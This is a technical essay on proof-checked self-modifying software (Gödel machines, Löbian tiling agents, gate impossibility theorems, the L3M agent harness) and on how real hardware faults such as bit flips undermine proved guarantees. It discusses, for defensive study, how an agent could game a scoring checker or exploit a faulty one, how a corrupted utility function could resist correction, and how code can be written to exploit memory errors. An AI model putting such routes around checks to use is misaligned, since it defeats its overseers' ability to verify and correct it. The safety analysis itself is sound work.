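Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its surroundings, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. Maximising expected reward is different from obeying a rule that the setting must never exceed 100. The machine might accept a tiny chance of exceeding the limit in return for a large enough gain elsewhere, unless its axioms forbid this.

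#### From a candidate to a switch

The proof searcher runs short programs that generate proofs using six instructions. Three of these instructions add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference, and delete a theorem to save space. The other three are more unusual and let the machine turn an idea for a change into a rewrite of its own code.

First, an instruction called set-switchprog stores a candidate program under the name switchprog. This program can change any part of p, including the proof searcher, but it doesn't run yet.

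The machine may then need facts about its current state. Deriving them from the initial state would be extremely slow because the machine would have to work through every step since it started. The instruction state2theorem instead reads the relevant bits and turns them directly into a theorem, such as that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at time 7775555. Schmidhuber justifies this by saying that the computation so far has already demonstrated the theorem. That holds if the machine computes and reads its bits correctly, which a faulty memory chip can prevent.

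The aim is to prove a target theorem. The machine has a bit called switchbit, normally 0, and the target theorem compares two possible futures from some time t₁:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

On the left, the machine runs switchprog. On the right, it keeps the present program and continues searching.

The check instruction tests whether the last line of the proof has this form. If so, and if enough time remains before t₁, the instruction sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to switchprog. The initial program has no other way to set switchbit or start switchprog.

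Suppose a candidate would save the heater controller 1 millisecond per request, the controller is expected to receive another million requests, and switching takes 10 seconds. Switching would then gain 990 seconds of computing time. If the machine can prove this, and also that it would gain less by continuing to search, it has proved its target theorem. But if switchprog would delete the proof searcher, and another minute of searching would find a routine that saves 2 milliseconds per request, waiting would gain almost 2,000 seconds and the target theorem would be false.

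#### What Theorem 4.1 establishes

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 states that if the axioms are consistent, any switch made in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that running the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. This follows because not switching means continuing to search, so its utility already accounts for everything the searcher might find later. A target theorem therefore compares the candidate with all those later candidates at once.

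A change is "globally optimal" only compared with what this particular searcher would go on to find, using these axioms and the remaining time. If the searcher is too slow to find anything else, even a small improvement counts as optimal.

Assuming that the axioms are consistent is also not enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. Leaving faults out of the hardware axioms does not make them inconsistent, but the theorem applies to a real machine only if the axioms are true of it. Schmidhuber outlines a separate version for hardware that sometimes makes errors.

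The idea that one proof covers all later rewrites comes from a remark outside Theorem 4.1, where Schmidhuber writes that any proof of a target theorem automatically proves the change good for all further changes it affects. The reasoning is that utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that today's rewrite is worthwhile must account for its consequences, including later rewrites. If today's rewrite leads to a terrible one next year, that lowers today's utility.

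This makes the proof more valuable but much harder to find. The heater's updater only has to prove that four lines of code respect a limit, while a Gödel machine has to prove something about everything its successors will ever do. Schmidhuber points out that a proof needn't calculate either utility, only show which is higher. For example, it might be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the negligible time the change takes.

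The search for a proof can also be impractically slow. The initial searcher gives each proof-generating program w a share of the time proportional to a probability P(w), which is smaller for longer programs. This finds a proof within a constant factor of the time that the best w would need, but the factor is about 1/P(w). If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has P(w) = 10⁻²⁰. A computer running a billion steps a second would need over 3,000 years to give that program its first step. Schmidhuber expects the machine to improve its own searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the original one.

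### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

Ideally, a self-improving system could approve a successor without predicting each of its decisions. It might reason that the successor acts only on proofs, so its actions will be fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this reasoning in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of a very similar agent, which can then approve another, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

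Suppose the heater's current updater must decide whether to install a new updater that uses the same logic, T. By reading the new updater's code, the current one can prove that the new one installs a routine only if T proves the routine safe. To conclude that every routine the new updater installs will be safe, the current updater must also prove, for every routine, that if T proves the routine safe, then the routine is safe.

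No consistent T of the usual kind can prove, for every routine, that the routine is safe if T proves it safe. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. Take a routine that always returns 228, and let φ be the claim that it is safe. If T could prove □φ → φ for every routine, it could do so for this one, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that this routine is safe. The same argument applies to every other routine, so T would also certify the dangerous ones.

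Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the extra axiom that φ is false. Then T′ can prove that T doesn't prove φ. If T doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so T′ has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent. This means that adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, so T proves φ.

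One way around the obstacle is to give the first updater a stronger logic, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. That updater can then approve a successor that uses T. But the successor can only approve an updater with a still weaker logic, so the logic weakens with each generation. A system built with a million layers of such axioms would be unable to approve another successor after a million generations.

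Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some settings, but considered them only a partial solution. They extended their approach to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows and, very crudely, to probabilistic ones. How a self-modifying agent should make decisions under uncertainty remained an open problem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also remarked that first-order logic fits a computer chip better than it fits most environments. This is reasonable, because engineers design chips so that each instruction has one exact result, while actions in a kitchen or a market have no such guarantee. But a single exception makes a first-order premise about a chip false. To reason with a premise like "This instruction gives the right answer except about once in a quadrillion times", an agent needs probabilities, the part of the theory that they left least developed.

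Löb's theorem doesn't affect Milawa, because a new checker needs only a proof that the initial checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. No checker has to prove that provable statements are true. That assurance comes from outside, either from people who trust the initial logic or from the proof in HOL4. The heater's updater could work the same way. It would approve a new updater after proving that the new one installs only routines with proofs in the original logic, and the engineers would be the ones trusting that this logic is sound.

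A Gödel machine can't use this solution so easily, because it compares actual utilities. If its successor will make further changes based on proofs, the machine needs a way to conclude that those changes will be good. Löb's theorem restricts how it can do that when the successor reasons from the same axioms, which makes Schmidhuber's remark about later rewrites harder to put into practice.

Another way to avoid the problem is to let the agent rewrite its methods but not the program that checks its proofs, as Li and colleagues did with their theorem-proving agent. Their checker rechecks each proof against the original theorem instead of relying on the agent's reports of success, and it rejects proofs containing commands that could substitute a different theorem. It also protects its own files and runs the agent's code in separate processes. These precautions matter as much as the logic does,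 because the agent rewrites code next to its own scoring system.

### Limits on any automatic gate

A gate is any automatic procedure that decides whether to accept a proposed change. Ideally it would accept every real improvement and nothing else. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that no gate can do this for all programs, and they checked their three main theorems in Lean.

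They use a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose that the current program scores 0 and that a gate V always reaches a decision. Someone can then write a candidate that runs V on the candidate itself and does the opposite of what V's decision would justify:

- If V accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It scores 0, so V has accepted something that is no improvement.
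- If V rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying mathematics is old. For a gate that judges single candidates, their result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

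They also rule out several workarounds. One is to require only a search procedure that returns some improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. A similar construction makes this procedure fail, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Random decisions don't help either, because a computer could turn a random gate that is right at least two-thirds of the time into one that is always right by working through every possible sequence of coin tosses. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

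This is a limited problem for proof-gated rewriting, because it only rules out a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. If its logic is sound, a gate that demands proofs never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that under their measure it will miss infinitely many good ones. One reason is that proving an improvement may require proving that the current program would otherwise run forever, and no sound logic can prove this for every program that does. For the heater, a missed improvement means that a slightly slower routine stays in place. The harm could be much greater for a system that has to keep improving to be useful.

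#### Testing within a time limit

The impossibility disappears if the gate measures only what happens within fixed limits. Suppose each candidate has T steps to output 1, and there are at most B candidates. The gate can then run them all and pick one that does better than the current program. The self-referring candidate has to run the gate in order to do the opposite of the gate's decision, but this takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

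But the guarantee then applies only to the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise this score but lower the program's real performance. Suppose there are 10 tasks, and the first program solves all of them but is too slow to finish any within the limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first change makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another, so the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. After five such changes, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5.

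Nobody in this example is trying to deceive the gate, and each decision is correct by the gate's standard. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting occasionally with a larger limit, which would reveal the lost tasks.

A sequence of proofs about the true score can't drift in this way. If sound proofs show that each program is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. This gives proofs an important advantage over benchmark tests for programs that change themselves many times. But the advantage applies only to properties the specification covers, and the heater's specification doesn't cover speed.

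### L3M: guarantees for agents that extend themselves

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system from Amazon that takes a more modest approach. L3M is a harness, the software that lets a language model use tools, run programs and work with other agents. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. They aim to let an agent write itself new tools without gaining new powers. They don't try to prove that the new code is an improvement or even that it works.

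When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each thing the agent may do, such as changing files in certain folders or contacting certain websites. Every operation that affects the outside world needs the matching token. Only one part of the code can make each kind of token. A web page may lead the model to try something forbidden, but the model still won't have the token it needs.

Suppose that an agent keeps having to count the unfinished items in a folder of code. It can write a small Lean program to do this, and L3M makes three checks before offering the program as a tool:

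1. The program must have a restricted form. It can't create tokens, use unsafe features or add axioms beyond Lean's standard three. L3M checks the form before Lean processes the program fully, because that processing can itself run code.
2. The program's type must list the kinds of access it uses. The counting program lists only reading files. If it also tried to fetch a web page, Lean would reject it.
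3. The kinds of access on the list must be among those open to agent-written programs, and the agent must already hold tokens for them.

This resembles the heater's updater, but the developers have proved less about it. One theorem is that an accepted program directly names only approved components. Eisenach and colleagues argue that this check and the others would together confine a malicious program. They have tested that claim but haven't proved it, and they state that there is no safety theorem for a whole session.

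Other theorems cover agents that create further agents. A new agent's permissions never exceed those that its parent holds for passing on, and a parent can lend only as much of its computing budget as it has left. Eisenach and colleagues found that even the first agent's immediate child can have permissions beyond those recorded for the first agent, because a child also receives access to its parent's own branches of stored work, which the parent's record doesn't list. Their theorem allows for these additions at each generation, since an invariant has to be exactly right to survive repeated steps.

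L3M's trusted base consists of the person who sets the initial permissions and some software. The software includes Lean's proof checker and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several standard programs and the interface to the model provider. The trusted base doesn't list the processors and memory chips that this software runs on.

One assumption does concern the hardware. L3M can undo an agent's changes to a file by restoring a saved copy, and a theorem states that the restored bytes will match the old ones. The theorem explicitly assumes that the storage system returns the same bytes it received. The developers call this a named assumption and record what observation would show it to be false. They could also assume that a processor adds correctly or that a memory chip keeps its bits intact, but the assumption that all the hardware works correctly would be false on any machine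 that ever made an error.

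## How often real hardware computes wrongly

Any computer can produce a wrong result, but the error rate varies greatly with the individual chip and its location. One defective chip can make an error every few weeks, while most others of the same model never show the defect.

### Physical causes

When a particle strike flips a stored bit, the bit stays wrong until something overwrites it. *When zero becomes one* (Pickard, 2024) describes a 2003 Belgian election in which an electronic voting system gave one candidate 4,096 unexplained votes. Because 4,096 is 2¹², a single flipped bit in the count would explain all of them.

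Chips can also compute wrongly because a signal arrives late. A clock divides a processor's work into steps, and at each tick the circuits store whatever values have reached them. When a simple adder adds 1 to 127 (01111111 in binary), the carry has to pass through seven positions before the leftmost bit can change from 0 to 1. If the tick comes just before the last carry arrives, the adder stores 00000000, which is 0, instead of 128. Adding 1 to 2 needs no carry, so the same adder gets that right. Designers leave a margin between the slowest signal and the tick, but transistors slow down when the supply voltage dips and as they age, which uses up part of that margin.

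In the early 2010s, engineers worried mainly about radiation, voltage and ageing. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) argue from Google's experience that manufacturing defects are now a major threat too. Manufacturers can rarely afford more than a few minutes of testing per chip. A chip with a marginal defect may pass and then fail at a different combination of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Some defects also get worse after the tests. Of the defective chips that Google returned for detailed analysis, 29% failed tests that they had previously passed. The vendors couldn't reproduce any fault in another 36%.

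### Where errors land

An error in memory can change a program's data, such as the heater's limit of 100, or its instructions. On x86, the instruction byte B8 loads a number into the register eax. Flipping one bit turns it into B9, which loads the number into ecx instead. The 100 then goes into the wrong register, and eax keeps its old value. The same thing happens if the byte in memory is correct but the circuit that decodes instructions misreads it. Errors in registers and arithmetic units leave the stored program intact but corrupt the values it uses.

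Many computers have error-correcting memory, but the safety engineer Dewi Daniels points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that it doesn't help with bit flips in the processor's own caches and registers.

Some parts of a chip are much more sensitive to bit flips than others. Pickard describes an experiment at the University of Rochester in which researchers injected six to seven billion bit flips into an Arm chip design for AI. Flips in the registers did no harm in 99.99% of cases, but flips in some other blocks caused errors 30–40% of the time. The block most in need of protection supplies the model's weights for multiplication. The chip uses each weight several times, so one wrong weight can spoil several results.

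Real errors are also often more complex than the single bit flip that turns 100 into 228. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulating faults in the logic gates of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Most of the bit-flip errors involved more than one bit. Other faults turned the result into zero, infinity or a code meaning "not a number".

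### From a failure rate to a number of errors

Engineers usually express error rates in FIT, which stands for failures in time. One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. If N devices each have a rate of F and run for t hours, then

expected failures = N × F × t / 10⁹

Pickard gives a rate below 50 FIT per megabyte for modern flip-flops, the basic storage circuits inside a processor. One megabyte of them would have a bit flip less than once in 2,000 years, and most flips never affect the program.

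Defective chips produce wrong outputs far more often. Mitra and colleagues tested processors they already knew could corrupt data silently, and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking. They also added checks to thousands of real training workloads on defective AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations) and found a median of 916,000 per billion hours, or about one wrong output per chip every 45 days.

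They also estimate that about 1,000 of every million chips in Google's fleet have manufacturing defects that cause silent corruption. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then contain about 100 such chips, and in a day they would produce

100 × 916,000 × 24 / 10⁹ ≈ 2.2 wrong outputs

This rough estimate treats the median chip as the average one, so it is too low if a few chips make errors much more often than the rest. But Google removes defective chips when it finds them, which lowers the number. The share of silently corrupting chips ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and Mitra and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds because their tests miss some defects.

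### Measurements from AI training

In 2009, Google published a field study of errors in its servers' memory chips. In 2021, Google and Facebook (now Meta) each reported that some of their processors were miscomputing without warning. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines and warns that such errors could take months of engineering time to debug.

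Training a large AI model makes these errors more noticeable because thousands of chips work on one calculation. In its first *Gemini* (2023) report, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious statistics and compared the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats involved real hardware corruption. The system therefore found corruption in about one step in 6,700 (0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015). The true rate may be higher, since an error that left the statistics looking normal would not have triggered a repeat.

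Meta published a more detailed count in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which lists 678 unexpected interruptions to training on about 32,000 GPUs. Meta attributed 37 of these to numerical errors or silent corruption and traced all 37 to seven servers. Some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Nvidia GPUs process data in groups of 32 threads, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* found error patterns that line up with these groups. This grouping may explain why exactly 32 parameters changed.

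Meta's job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, the 678 interruptions occurred over about 74 days, and numerical errors or silent corruption stopped the job about once every two days. Google's figures give an estimate of 0.7 wrong outputs a day for a cluster of this size. The agreement is partly luck, because the two companies use different chips and not every wrong output stops a job. Still, it suggests the estimate is not wildly wrong.

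Some errors that operators count as silent corruption may come from software. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists numerically unstable calculations and race conditions among the causes. A race condition is a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. But Meta's 37 cases probably came mostly from hardware, since software bugs would be unlikely to keep occurring on the same seven servers out of thousands.

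*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the problems Meta met when it began using AMD's MI350X GPUs at scale. The rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak as Meta has dealt with these problems.

### Aircraft and satellites

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air accident investigators, BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the American investigators' account on the website NTSB Reports (2025).

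Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Fortune (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets were potentially affected. The European regulator's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (EASA, 2025), issued the same day as the announcement, required airlines to replace or modify a particular flight-control computer before the next flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied the requirement to about 550 aircraft registered in the United States.

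These official notices confirm the action, but both call a computer malfunction a possible contributing factor, and neither mentions radiation. The physicist Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey doubts that the sun was responsible, because solar activity was normal that day. He suspects a cosmic ray from an exploding star instead, according to Newser's *Cosmic Ray From Distant Star Suspected in Jet Emergency*. The American investigation was still open when Daniels wrote about it in May 2026.

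The software seems to have mattered as much as the radiation. In its alert to airlines, *ATA 27* (2025), Airbus says that only one version of the software on one model of the computer was vulnerable, and tells airlines to go back to the previous version. If Airbus is right, a software update made the same hardware less able to cope with a flipped bit. Daniels guesses that the update added functions without enough cross-checking or spare copies of critical data.

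Solar storms can greatly increase the number of bit flips at flight altitude. At the peak of a storm in November 2025, aircraft memory could have had around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte, according to an estimate quoted by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity.

Satellites get even more radiation. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put one of Google's AI accelerators, a TPU, in a proton beam to estimate how it would behave in low orbit. It made about one silent error for every 17 rad of radiation. They expect a shielded satellite to receive 150 rad a year, which would cause about 150 / 17 ≈ 9 silent errors per chip. If a chip runs a model once a second, that is roughly one error per 3 million runs. They consider this rate probably acceptable for running a finished model, but want more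 research on how it would affect training. Flights can test such estimates directly. In November 2025, the satellite Starcloud-1 carried an Nvidia H100 GPU into orbit, as IEEE Spectrum reported.

One upset can also spoil a whole series of results. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a beam test of a small image classifier meant to recognise ten pictures. During one event, the classifier gave the same wrong answer for 39 pictures in a row, while running at its normal speed and with nothing unusual in the system log.

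Some published figures for space conflict. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) gives typical rates for on-chip memory of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day in low orbit and 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ in the much higher geostationary orbit. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites 16 million flips a day for one satellite. At the low-orbit rate, that satellite would need about 4 million gigabytes of memory to have that many flips, so the figure must describe very different conditions or be wrong.

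Converting the other rates to FIT makes them easier to compare:

| Hardware | Source | FIT | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB of flip-flops | Pickard | Under 50 | Over 2,000 years |
| 1 MB of on-chip memory in low orbit | *Safe-NEureka* | 170,000 | 250 days |
| Defective processor on the ground | Mitra and colleagues | 820,000 | 51 days |
| Defective AI accelerator on the ground | Mitra and colleagues | 916,000 | 45 days |
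| TPU in low orbit (estimate) | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 1 million | 41 days |
| 1 MB of on-chip memory in geostationary orbit | *Safe-NEureka* | 1.6 million | 27 days |
| 1 GB of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm | SIDC | 60 billion | 1 minute |

The rows count slightly different things, since a flipped memory bit often does no harm but a wrong output is a failure. Even so, a healthy TPU in low orbit would make silent errors about as often as a defective accelerator does on the ground.

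Attackers can also cause faults deliberately, so the rate of random faults is not an upper bound on how often hardware computes wrongly. Zheng and colleagues list an attack in which 13 flipped bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

### Defective cores

A modern processor contains several cores, each able to run a program by itself, and a manufacturing defect usually affects only one of them. For someone relying on a proof checker, a defective core is more worrying than an occasional random bit flip because it can repeat a mistake.

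Suppose a checker has probability p of wrongly accepting a bad proof because of a hardware error. The obvious precaution is to run it twice and require both runs to accept. The probability that both runs are wrong is

p × r

where r is the probability that the second run goes wrong given that the first one did. For random particle strikes the two runs are nearly independent, so r is about equal to p. If p is one in a billion, the chance of two wrong acceptances is about one in a billion billion. But if the core's adder always gets 127 + 1 wrong and the checker has to do that sum, r is 1 and the second run adds no protection.

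Real defects usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Mitra and colleagues say that a defective chip may not make an error every time it runs the same program, because its voltage, temperature and internal state vary. They cite experiments in which repeating a calculation on the same chip often exposed a defect. But r differs from one defect to another, and nobody knows its value for an undiscovered defect, so a checker's user can't assume that it is small.

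Average error rates also hide how unevenly this risk is spread. If one accelerator in 1,000 makes errors at 916,000 FIT and the rest make none from this cause, the average is 916 FIT, or one error per chip every 125 years. The defective chip, however, makes about eight errors a year. A program that spends years rewriting itself on one machine therefore faces either no risk from such defects or a large one.

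The owner of a group of servers may not know which ones are defective. For one type of server that Google uses in large numbers, a few days of testing before the machines went into service found only 12% of the defective ones. Google found the other 88% afterward.

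## How a hardware fault defeats a property that was proved

The heater's updater checks a proof once and then relies on it until the next replacement, which could be years away. The proof shows that every instruction in the machine model preserves the invariant. But it doesn't cover a stray particle changing memory without any instruction running, after which the invariant may be false even if every instruction has worked correctly. Security researchers call this kind of weakness a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap, because something changes between the check and the use of its result.

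### A checked program on faulty memory

Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, measured how much damage memory errors can do when security relies on a proved property. A Java virtual machine runs Java programs, including untrusted ones, in the same memory as its own trusted code. Before running an untrusted program, it checks the program's types to ensure that a variable declared as a reference to one kind of object never refers to an incompatible kind. Researchers had proved Java's type system sound, with machine-checked proofs for parts of the language, so this check should have kept untrusted programs away from the virtual machine's private data.

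All those proofs assume that "the computer faithfully executes its specified instruction set", and therefore that a program reads back from memory the same word it wrote. A reference is a memory address, so if one of its bits flips, it becomes a different address, and the object there may have a different type. If it does, the program treats one type of object as another, even though its text hasn't changed and would still pass the type check. The separation between the program and the trusted code depends on this never happening.

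Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed the check and could take over the virtual machine after a memory error. They calculated that it could exploit about 70% of single-bit errors in its own data space. They also simulated memory errors by flipping random bits anywhere in the physical memory of a computer running IBM's virtual machine. The program took over the virtual machine in 998 of 3,032 trials (33%), and at most 400 trials (13%) ended in a crash. The rest had no visible effect, mostly because the flip fell outside the program's data. On Sun's virtual machine, the program succeeded in 112 of 292 trials. About 15 more trials on IBM's virtual machine used real memory errors, and the program succeeded roughly as often as predicted.

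By contrast, an earlier study estimated that a memory error in the instructions of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, would compromise its security only about 0.1% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from the programs, since ssh wasn't designed to exploit memory errors. Type checking doesn't distinguish programs that exploit memory errors from those that don't, because it relies on the assumption that no such errors occur.

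Govindavajhala and Appel warn that their technique also applies to proof-carrying code, which the heater's updater uses. An engineer who accepts code from strangers therefore can't estimate the danger from the hardware's error rate alone, because a stranger may have chosen how the code behaves when an error occurs.

### A flipped bit in the updater

In the heater controller, the effect of a flip depends on where it happens and when.

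The installed routine's instruction for loading the limit holds the number 100 in 32 bits, three of which are 1. If one of those three flips, the limit falls to 36, 68 or 96. The house may get cold, but the routine still never returns more than 100. Flipping any of the other 29 bits raises the limit, to at least 101 and at most just over two billion, if the processor treats the number as unsigned. The error lasts only until the next replacement overwrites the routine.

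A bit flip in a candidate routine is harmless if it happens before the check. The checker reads 228, no valid proof can show that the output stays below 100, and the updater rejects the candidate. If the same bit flips just after the checker has read it, the updater copies 228 into place. The installed routine then has no valid proof, although the updater performed every step in the right order. Comparing the routine with the copy in the spare area wouldn't reveal the error, because both contain 228.

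The checker's decision is also a stored bit, say 1 for accept and 0 for reject. A flip from 1 to 0 makes the controller lose a good candidate, while a flip from 0 to 1 makes the updater install one that failed the check. A wrong installation of this kind can happen only after a rejection, so the risk grows with the number of rejections. If an AI agent submits a thousand failed candidates for every successful one, this fault has a thousand opportunities to occur per replacement.

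Faults in the checker's own code can last longer. On x86, the short forms of "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" begin with the bytes 74 and 75, which differ in one bit. Flipping that bit makes the checker take the wrong branch. Engineers would soon notice if the checker started rejecting every valid proof, but a flip that disabled the test for one rarely used rule would be much harder to notice, because valid proofs would still pass. The checker would stay faulty until someone reloaded it, and an agent that keeps trying variations until something passes might find the fault by accident.

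The worst place for a flip is the specification. To work out what a candidate's proof must establish, the updater has to store the limit of 100 somewhere. If that number becomes 228, the condition for a candidate with c := 228 is

(x ≤ 228 ⇒ x ≤ 228) and (x > 228 ⇒ 228 ≤ 228)

Both halves are true, so the proof is valid and the checker is right to accept it. A second checker on another computer would also accept it if given the same specification. After the other faults, the updater still has the right limit, and a fresh check against it would reject the code the controller is running. Here the updater no longer has the right limit, so every later proof is correct but proves the wrong statement.

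At first nothing happens, because the installed routine never returns more than 100 and so never exceeds 228 either. The heater becomes dangerous only when a later candidate that returns more than 100 is installed. If the flip had been in the installed routine, the next replacement would have erased it, but in this case the next replacement may put 228 into the routine. The updater preserves the invariant "the routine never exceeds the stored limit" the whole time.

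### False premises in a Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same weak points, and a few more because it reasons about its own memory. Its program can set switchbit only through the check instruction, but a hardware fault can change the bit directly.

Whether a flipped switchbit does damage depends on the machine's design. In Schmidhuber's description, the check instruction itself starts switchprog, so a stray 1 in switchbit may have no effect. In a design that reads the bit to decide whether to switch, one flip could trigger the switch. In either design, a fault in the program counter could send the processor straight to switchprog. The processor would then run whatever candidate the proof searcher last stored there, probably one with no proof. Since switchprog can overwrite the proof searcher, there may be no later rewrite to repair the damage.

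Faults can also enter through the instruction state2theorem, which turns the contents of memory into a theorem. Schmidhuber recognised that a value might change while the machine is reading it, so a fixed routine first checks whether the bits are safe to read. This routine can predict changes that the program will make, but not those caused by a particle strike.

Sometimes the resulting premise is false but consistent with the machine's other premises. Suppose a candidate would save 1 millisecond per request, switching takes 10 seconds, and another 1,000 requests are expected. Switching would lose 9 seconds. But if the bit worth 2²⁰ is wrong when the machine reads the number of requests, it gets 1,049,576 and can prove a gain of about 1,040 seconds. No axiom fixes the number of requests, so there is no contradiction. Theorem 4.1 assumes only that the axioms are consistent, so the switch would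 still be globally optimal according to the theorem. The error affects only conclusions that depend on this number.

A premise that contradicts the axioms is much more dangerous. Suppose bits 6 to 9 of memory should always be 1001, and the machine can prove from its axioms that nothing has changed them. If bit 8 flips, state2theorem produces the theorem that they are 1011. The new theorem is actually true, and the false premise is the hardware axiom that memory keeps what the program wrote. But the machine now has both, and in classical logic a contradiction proves anything:

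1. Bit 8 is 0. (This follows from the axioms.)
2. Bit 8 is 0, or switching to switchprog is an improvement. (This follows from line 1.)
3. Bit 8 is not 0. (This comes from state2theorem.)
4. Switching to switchprog is an improvement. (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)

The last line is a target theorem, and the same four steps work for any switchprog, including one that erases the whole machine. The check instruction tests only the form of the last line, so it would accept this proof. Theorem 4.1 no longer applies because it assumes consistency, which no longer holds. The proof is also short once the machine has both statements about bit 8, and the proof searcher gives more time to short programs.

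How long the danger lasts depends on the fault. The machine clears the current proof each time it tries a new proof-generating program, so an error from a single misreading soon disappears. But a flipped bit in memory stays, and any later program that reads it can run into the same contradiction. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic predictions can be wrong without contradicting the observations, so using them would avoid some of these contradictions.

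A fault in the utility function would be the hardest to repair. A Gödel machine may adopt a new utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Suppose the old one subtracts a million points for every setting above 100, and a bit flip removes the minus sign. The machine then gains a million points for each such setting and looks for rewrites that send settings like 228 more often. It would also use the corrupted function to evaluate any proposal to restore the minus sign, and that function counts the repair as a loss. The heater's updater does not score repairs this way, so an engineer who noticed the wrong limit could correct it.

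### Faults that later versions inherit

Restarting an ordinary program from a clean copy usually removes an error caused by a transient fault. A program that rewrites itself may have no clean copy of its latest version and may build the next version from the damaged one.

A proof gate blocks some of this. If an agent copies a limit of 228 from the damaged routine into its next candidate, the checker rejects the candidate. The gate also helps when the fault is in the AI that writes the code. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the parameters of language models and sorted the wrong answers by type. With few flips, most wrong answers were coherent but had faulty logic. On programming tasks, every corrupted answer was meaningless text once the rate passed about one flip per billion bits, or about 112 flips in a model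 with 7 billion 16-bit parameters.

A human reader could easily miss a logic error in coherent code. The proof checker will still reject the code if the error violates the specification, so the hardware that runs the AI is outside the trusted base.

But the gate can't stop an error in the specification or one that the specification doesn't cover. Suppose the stored limit has become 228 and the updater then replaces itself, requiring a proof that the new updater accepts only what the old one would have accepted. The new updater will also use 228. The error is now as permanent as a mistake by the original programmer, even though the memory cell that flipped is working normally again. Moving the software to a new computer would copy the wrong limit, and error-correcting memory would preserve it.

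Rewriting can also remove a program's protection against faults. A cautious programmer might end the heater routine with a second test that returns 100 if the result is greater than 100. In the machine model this test never changes the result, so an agent can delete it for speed and easily prove that the shorter routine meets the specification. On the real controller, the test might have caught a flipped bit in the first limit. The more thoroughly an agent optimises its code for a machine that never fails, the more of these precautions it is likely to remove.

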